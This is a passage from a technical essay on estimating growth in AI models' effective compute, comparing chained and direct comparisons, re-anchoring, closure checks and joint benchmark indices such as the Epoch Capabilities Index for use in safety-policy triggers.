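The link error in PISA reading from 2000 to 2018 is 4.04 points, barely more than the 3.93 points for a single link. Six independent links of 3.93 points each would have produced an error of 9.6. The error is smaller because the OECD rescored each earlier round with the 2018 values, which amounts to a direct comparison. It therefore depends on how well the two rounds match, not on how many rounds came between them. Science is a partial exception, since its error more than doubles between the shortest span and the next. The SAT's long equating chain does add up its links, which is why Guo, Liu and colleagues modelled its drift as a random walk.

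When the OECD estimates a trend over more than two rounds, it has to account for correlated errors in the links between rounds. It uses these correlations to simulate 2,000 sets of scores with no real change, then measures how large a false trend appears.

Link errors also miss any shift that affects every country equally, because the OECD aligns the two scales before comparing them and assumes that the differences between old and new averages cancel across countries. Link error can also be defined in more than one way. Until 2012, PISA used a method based on how much a trend depends on the choice of questions. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, found that the newer method reflects different kinds of uncertainty and is not a more general version of the old one. A published link error is therefore best read as a minimum.

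The OECD made several changes to PISA in 2015, including a move to computers and a new treatment of questions that students didn't reach. It chose to count the effect of such changes as part of the uncertainty in the trend instead of recalculating past results. A developer that changes its test set can likewise either score the old models again or report a wider uncertainty range.

### Limits of the comparison

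The size of the drift in supermarket data doesn't carry over to effective compute. That drift comes from weights that change while prices rise and fall, whereas effective compute mostly rises. A chain of models is also likely to have far fewer than 64 links. A developer that measures loss on a mix of datasets can cause a similar problem by changing the proportions with each new model, but keeping them fixed avoids it.

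Price statisticians can sometimes check a chained index for drift because prices often return to an earlier level. When they do, the index should return to its earlier level too, and any difference is drift. AI developers cannot use this check because no new model returns to the effective compute of an old one. They have to create their own by measuring the same span in two ways.

Drift in educational tests comes from changing the questions, so it is a closer analogy than price-index drift to a developer replacing a saturated benchmark. Developers can use the same remedy of repeating some questions. PISA's method of estimating the link error is harder to copy, because PISA can compare old and new averages for dozens of countries, while a developer may have only a handful of old models to score again.

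Effective-compute multipliers can depend on scale, a problem that neither price indices nor educational tests face. The OECD applies the same link error to scores of 400 and 600, but the gain from a new training method can be several times larger at one level of compute than at another. An error measured on small models may therefore be a poor estimate of the error on large ones.

Scale dependence also weakens the case for averaging over many reference points, as GEKS does. Averaging makes sense for prices because each reference point gives an imperfect estimate of the same quantity. But the earlier multipliers of 4 against a Transformer and 6.9 against an LSTM were both correct, and their geometric mean of 5.3 would be wrong for both comparisons.

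## Direct comparison, re-anchoring and joint estimation

To reduce drift, a developer can compare the new model directly with the last assessed one, periodically compare models with a fixed reference (re-anchoring), or estimate the strength of all its models together (joint estimation). Each method removes some errors but leaves others, and each requires the developer to preserve something in advance, such as an old model, an old training method or a large set of overlapping test results.

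### Direct comparison with the last assessed model

Direct comparison takes three steps:

1. After a full assessment, archive everything needed to run the assessed model, including its weights, its tokenizer, the code that runs it, and the settings and tools it had during testing.
2. When a new model is ready, score both models on today's test set, with the same settings.
3. Convert the two scores into one multiplier, using one curve.

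Scoring a model takes little compute. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so scoring a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than two-millionths of the compute needed to train it on 2 trillion tokens. Keeping an old model in working order while chips and software change is more of a burden. The loss series that Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist published go back to Claude 1 and GPT-3.5, which suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI can manage this. A developer that needs only the last assessed model has an easier job, because it has to keep each model only until the next full assessment.

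Direct comparison avoids the errors that intermediate models and changes of test set or curve would introduce. It doesn't correct errors in the curve itself, and it misses any gain that the test doesn't measure. It also needs a test that suits both models, which becomes harder to find as the gap between them grows.

### When several short links beat one long one

A chain of short comparisons can be more accurate than a single direct comparison between distant model generations. The direct comparison has only one error, but that error is often larger than the error in a short comparison.

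To find the best number of links, let each link have a fixed error a, such as noise from the test set, and a further error b for each unit of distance. (Here a is an error, not the scaling exponent.) Distance is the natural logarithm of the multiplier. If n equal links cover a total distance D, each covers D/n and has a variance of a² + (bD/n)². With independent errors, the variance of the whole chain is

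n·a² + b²D²/n

Adding links increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when n = bD/a.

Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.15. For a 64-fold increase, D is 4.16 and the best number of links is 6.2, so the developer should use six. The table gives the typical error in the logarithm for different numbers of links. The last column assumes that every link has the same distance error, so the variance is n·a² + b²D².

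| Number of links | 4-fold span, independent errors | 64-fold span, independent errors | 64-fold span, shared distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

If the errors are independent, splitting the 64-fold span into six links gives a typical error of a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.9 for a single link. Even twenty links give a smaller error than one. If the links share the distance error, direct comparison is more accurate, because splitting the span adds fixed errors without reducing the distance error.

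The best link length is a/b, whatever the total span. In this example, that is about 1.95-fold. One link is better than two only if D is less than √2·a/b, which is about 2.6-fold here. At 4-fold, two links are slightly better, but the difference is too small to matter much. A developer that always compares with its last assessed model rarely has to cover a span much longer than 4-fold.

Real distance errors are usually partly shared. If their correlation between links is ρ, the best number of links becomes (bD/a)·√(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, four links are best for the 64-fold span, with an error of 0.53. At 0.9, two links are best, but they reduce the error only from 0.63, for a direct comparison, to 0.62.

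If a developer uses one scaling curve throughout, the links largely share the same distance error, and the developer should compare the first and last models directly. Short links help when each has its own source of distance error, such as a separate test chosen to suit the two models. If the developer scores each model only once, on one measure, the intermediate models' scores cancel and the number of links makes no difference.

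### Re-anchoring to a fixed reference

Re-anchoring replaces the running product with a new comparison against a fixed reference. The reference can be an old model that the developer keeps in working order, or a series of small runs trained with an old method whose code and data have been preserved. The series is more useful because the developer can score the runs again after changing the test set and fit a new curve in the old units. The developer can also train more runs if the original ones were badly tuned.

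Four runs of 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP take about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in total, roughly a thousandth of the compute for a 10^25-FLOP model. Adding a run of 10^23 FLOP raises the total tenfold.

Errors in comparisons with a fixed reference grow as new models move further from it. If the fitted exponent is 5 percent too low, the effective compute of a model with 1,000 times that of the largest reference run is overestimated by a factor of about 1.4. At a million times, the error is a factor of about 2.1. With the values of a and b used above, the typical error reaches a factor of 1.5 when the new model has 14 times the effective compute of the reference. At the recent pace of 15-fold a year estimated by Redwood Research, new models reach that point in about a year.

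The developer then needs larger reference runs or a newer reference. With a newer reference, it must measure the gap between the old and new references with particular care, because an error there affects every later estimate. Successive references also form a chain, though with fewer and longer links. A newer reference method can also change the units.

### How often to re-anchor

The developer first has to decide how large an error it can tolerate. Let T be the tolerated factor and s the typical error per link, in log units. With independent errors, the total after n links is s√n, so

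n ≤ (ln T / s)²

If each link has a 20 percent error and the developer tolerates a cumulative error of a factor of 1.5, s is 0.182 and ln T is 0.405, which gives n ≤ 4.9. The developer should re-anchor after four links, because a fifth would take the typical error just past 1.5.

This limit is generous in two ways. It applies to the typical error, so about a third of estimates at the limit would still be off by more than the tolerated factor. It also assumes that errors are independent.

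| Errors and requirement | Links before re-anchoring |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, typical error within a factor of 1.5 | 4 |
| Correlation of 0.3 between links, same requirement | 3 |
| Fully shared errors, same requirement | 2 |
| Independent errors, 95 percent of estimates within a factor of 1.5 | 1 |

Re-anchoring also doesn't reset the error to zero, because the comparison with the reference has its own error. If that error is also 20 percent, the comparison counts as one of the four links and leaves only three more. Re-anchoring is worthwhile only if the new comparison is more accurate than the chain it replaces, so a distant reference can make the estimate worse.

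### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which every entry has the same target, a loss of 3.28 on a fixed dataset. Since May 2024, contestants have competed to train a language model about the size of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to that loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. The record fell from 45 minutes at the start to under 3 minutes by January 2025.

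The contest has produced a long chain of records, each a small improvement on the one before. The overall speedup is still easy to calculate, because it is just the first time divided by the latest, or 45 / 3 = 15. The main remaining risk is luck, since the contest keeps its fastest runs and a run can reach the target by chance. The rules reduce this risk by requiring enough repeated runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

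The number of records is a poor measure of progress. An informal analysis found that training time fell by about 43 percent with each doubling of the record number at first, but by only about 31 percent after the twelfth record. Contestants had found the easier improvements by then, and they switched to a faster way of computing attention at about the same point.

The speedrun has several limits as a model for measuring effective compute:

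- Contestants minimize time rather than FLOP, so they can set a record by using the GPUs better without making training need less computation.
- They tune their methods to one small model, one dataset and one loss. The gains may be smaller or larger in a model with thousands of times as many parameters.
- A fixed target can't register an improvement that appears only beyond it, such as an ability that no model of this size has.

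A developer could copy the fixed target and the repeated runs but avoid some of these problems by counting FLOP, using several targets, and repeating the comparison at several model sizes.

### What a closure check can reveal

A closure check compares a chain with a direct measurement of the same span. If the two disagree by more than their errors can explain, one of them has drifted. The check takes little work if the developer already keeps its last assessed model running.

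In the earlier example, five links are each 10 percent too low, so the chain gives a 2.65-fold increase when the true increase is 4.5-fold. An accurate direct comparison would therefore differ from the chain by a factor of 1.7, or 0.53 in natural log units. Whether that gap is evidence of drift depends on the noise. If each link and the direct comparison have an independent error of 20 percent, the difference between the two results has a typical error of 0.45, so a gap of 0.53 could easily be chance. If the links are accurate to 5 percent and the direct comparison to 10 percent, the typical error falls to 0.14, and the same gap is strong evidence of drift.

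A noisy chain can therefore pass the check even when its bias is large enough to prevent an assessment. The check works best on chains that are already fairly precise.

What it can find also depends on what is new in the direct measurement.

| New in the direct measurement | Errors that the check can reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same scores, same curve) | None, because the results agree by arithmetic |
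| Fresh scores for the two end models | Random errors in old scores; bias from testing unfinished models |
| A different test set | Saturation, leaked questions and other faults in the old test |
| A curve from new reference runs | Poor tuning and fitting errors in the old curve |
| A capability measure for finished models | Gains from later training that loss leaves out |

A disagreement between the direct comparison and the chained estimate doesn't show which is wrong. The direct comparison may use a faulty test, or the two may measure different abilities. To find the source, the developer can split the chain. With eight links, it measures the first four directly, then the last four, and then splits whichever half disagrees. Three rounds are enough to reach a single link if only one is wrong, but a small bias in every link would appear in both halves.

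If the results agree, the developer can combine them by weighting each logarithm by the inverse of its variance. In the 64-fold example with independent errors, the six-link chain has an error of 0.35 and the direct comparison 0.63. Combining them reduces the error to 0.31, so even the less accurate measurement helps. Joint estimation extends this method to every available comparison.

### How joint estimation links models through shared tests

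*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, describes a way to place many models and tests on one scale. It gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores come closest to the known scores.

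Joint estimation makes it possible to compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have a slope of 2. Model Z scores 88 percent on the easy one and 27 percent on the hard one, which puts it 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 0.5 units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 1.5 units harder. Model X was run only on the easy benchmark and scored 50 percent, which puts it at that benchmark's difficulty. Model Y was run only on the hard one and scored 73 percent, which puts it 0.5 units above that benchmark's difficulty. Y is therefore 2 units more capable than X.

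With only one model connecting the benchmarks, this is still a chain, and any error in Z's scores carries over fully into the result. If twenty models have taken both benchmarks, errors in their individual scores largely cancel in the estimated difference in difficulty. The accuracy of joint estimation therefore depends on how much its data overlap. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

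The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. So does doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Choosing a different benchmark changed the results only slightly.

A joint fit gives each AI model one capability value, so chained and direct comparisons within it always agree, as they do in multilateral price indices. Checking whether they agree (a closure check) is therefore useless within a single fit. A better check is whether the fitted values predict actual scores. The predictions of Ho and colleagues' statistical model were typically off by about 10 percentage points, and a version that used straight lines instead of the S-shaped curve did about equally well.

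### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its public index. It fixes the scale with two models instead of a benchmark, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses a Bayesian model, which estimates every capability, difficulty and slope jointly and gives a range of plausible values for each. The index includes only AI models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, after adjustment for guessing and similar effects, which excludes those whose results are nearly all at the floor or ceiling.

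The usable range of a benchmark depends on its slope. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. An index benefits from including both, because ARC-AGI is better at separating models of similar strength and WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

The two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The table shows scores Epoch AI published from data as of 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led the index.

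| Model | Score | 90 percent interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 | 17.8 |

Even with joint estimation, distance from the anchors still widens intervals. GPT-5.1 is almost level with an anchor and has a narrow interval, while LLaMA-7B is far below both anchors and has a very wide one. Other factors also widen intervals. GPT-4 is less than 4 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its interval is wider than Claude Fable 5's, probably because GPT-4 has fewer informative scores.

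### Converting index points into compute

The index measures capability, and its fit makes no use of training compute. To get a multiplier, a developer needs a second step. It has to find a family of models that differ in compute but share one training method, score them on enough of the index's benchmarks, and measure how capability rises with compute. Ho and colleagues write this relationship as

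C = k·ln F + q

where F is training compute in FLOP, q represents the quality of the training method, and k is the slope that turns a capability difference Δ into a multiplier of e^(Δ/k).

They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and they used an average of 0.168 to calculate q for other models. They found that q rose by about 0.297 a year among frontier models. Their estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year is e^(0.297/0.168). Using each family's own k instead gives 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold.

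The estimated rate of improvement also depends on the estimation method. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models with known compute, they got 0.22 and a 2.7-fold yearly improvement in the frontier models. They think this k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A simple regression on compute and release date gave a 20-fold yearly improvement.

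Both models that anchor Epoch AI's scale also appear in the paper, so the paper's capability units can be roughly converted to Epoch AI's points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 in the paper and GPT-5 has 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 points. The table applies this conversion to a 4-fold trigger and to the 12.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

| Value of k | Points equal to a 4-fold increase | Multiplier from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 |
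|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 6.6 | 14 |
| 0.18 (LLaMA) | 5.9 | 18 |
| 0.168 (average) | 5.5 | 23 |
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 4.0 | 79 |

The multiplier ranges from 14 to 79 without any change in the models' scores. The interval for Claude Fable 5 adds a similar amount of uncertainty, corresponding to multipliers from 10 to 51 when k is at its average. An error in k is a shared distance error, so the developer can't remove it by adding benchmarks and has to train or find better reference families instead.

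All these figures also depend on extending the Llama trend well beyond its data. Llama 3.1-405B, the strongest model in the three families, scores 129, which is 21 points below GPT-5. The figures are in units of Llama training compute, but no one knows whether Llama's training methods could ever reach the capability of a current frontier model.

### Whether an index can settle a 4-fold trigger

At the average k, a 4-fold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 5.5 points, which is less than the width of Claude Fable 5's interval. Suppose Anthropic had last assessed Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7 (interval 155.6 to 159.8). Claude Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher, which corresponds to about 3.3 times the effective compute.

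If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90 percent interval for this multiplier is about 1.3 to 8.5. If the errors move together, it is about 2.5 to 4.5. The second assumption may be closer to the truth, because both models are above GPT-5 and an error in the scale would affect both. Both intervals include 4, so a cautious developer would go by the upper end and assess the model.

The published intervals can't show how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. Someone with the full output of the fit could find out by calculating the gap between the models in each simulated set of scores. Another option is to make the last assessed model one of the two anchors, so that every other interval describes the distance from the baseline that the policy uses.

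Index scores also help judge whether a model is on trend. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's finding that, on its own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. The gap is about four weeks of progress, and Anthropic considered it within the error bars.

Detecting a faster trend is harder. Ho and colleagues simulated sudden accelerations and found that their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Used that way, it would suit a threshold like Anthropic's for dramatically faster AI research, as long as the company has other evidence too.

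### When new data change old scores

In a joint fit, a new result can change the score of a model that wasn't retested. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly for this reason.

When a benchmark is new and very hard, most models score close to zero on it, so their scores give little information about its difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks. When stronger models later score well, the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope change, and so do the estimated capabilities of the other models scored on it. Those models were also scored on other benchmarks, so the revision spreads to the estimates for those benchmarks and the other models tested on them.

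The table compares the September 2026 scores with an earlier fit by Epoch AI that covered models up to December 2025.

| Model | Earlier fit | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 72.9 | 82.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 changed places. The gap between them moved by 2.2 points, which changes the multiplier between them by a factor of about 1.7 at the average k. The largest revision is to the weakest model, which is far from both anchors. The two fits used different data and different rules for including models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of new benchmarks. Adding old models probably wasn't the main cause of the revisions, because hardly any rankings changed when Epoch AI added pre-2023 models to the earlier fit. The biggest move was Claude 3 Haiku's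 fall from 97th to 102nd.

Smaller revisions also happen at the frontier. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. Neither explains the difference, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.6 in effective compute.

Revisions usually improve the estimates. The interval for GPT-5.2, for example, narrowed from 8.0 points in the earlier fit to 3.4 in September. In an ordinary chain, an old link keeps its original error unless someone measures it again. But a developer that mixes fits loses this benefit, because multipliers from different fits may not combine into a valid total. It should save every version of the index and recalculate the whole span after each new fit. It should also revisit past decisions not to assess a model, since a revision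 could push a model over the trigger months after its release.

Changes to the anchors can also cause revisions, and Epoch AI says it may revisit them as it adds models and benchmarks. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reply describes the upper anchor as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, but Epoch AI's earlier fit lists GPT-5 at the high setting with the same score of 150. If the setting did change, 150 was assigned to a somewhat stronger system, which would lower the scores of other models above 130. A fixed reference therefore has to specify the model's settings as well as the model.

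### What one number leaves out

Using a joint index means assuming that a single number can describe a model's capability. This assumption can fail when models have different strengths. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks. At the average k, GPT-6 Astra has about 1.6 times the effective compute of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index and about half as much on software engineering.

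*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four skill scores instead of one, partly in response to human test results. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles but close to chance on specialist science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. A single scale can't rank people and these models correctly on both tests. Four scales can, but a safety rule would then need four triggers or some way of combining the scores.

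The mix of benchmarks affects the result even when a single score summarizes a model's capability well. Ho and colleagues' method uses a model's average score on each benchmark, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it twice the weight. Fitting results on individual questions avoids this, but those results are often unavailable. Epoch AI used this approach for an index of mathematical ability, which it rescaled to the same two anchors.

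Developers may also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that AI companies report with benchmarks they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to doubling effective compute, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Scores from two versions of an index may not be comparable if the data behind them overlap too little. Anthropic's internal version includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, these benchmarks have too few links to the public data for Anthropic's scores to be directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

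A high score also doesn't establish what a model can do in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead the index.

For a safety policy, the most important omission is any dangerous ability that the benchmarks don't cover. A developer can fit the same kind of model to tests of the dangerous abilities it is worried about. Epoch AI has a cybersecurity index, which includes many benchmarks that its general index leaves out. But a specialised index has less data. For most of these indices, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5 and 95 percent on at least two benchmarks in the field, because the results would otherwise be too noisy.
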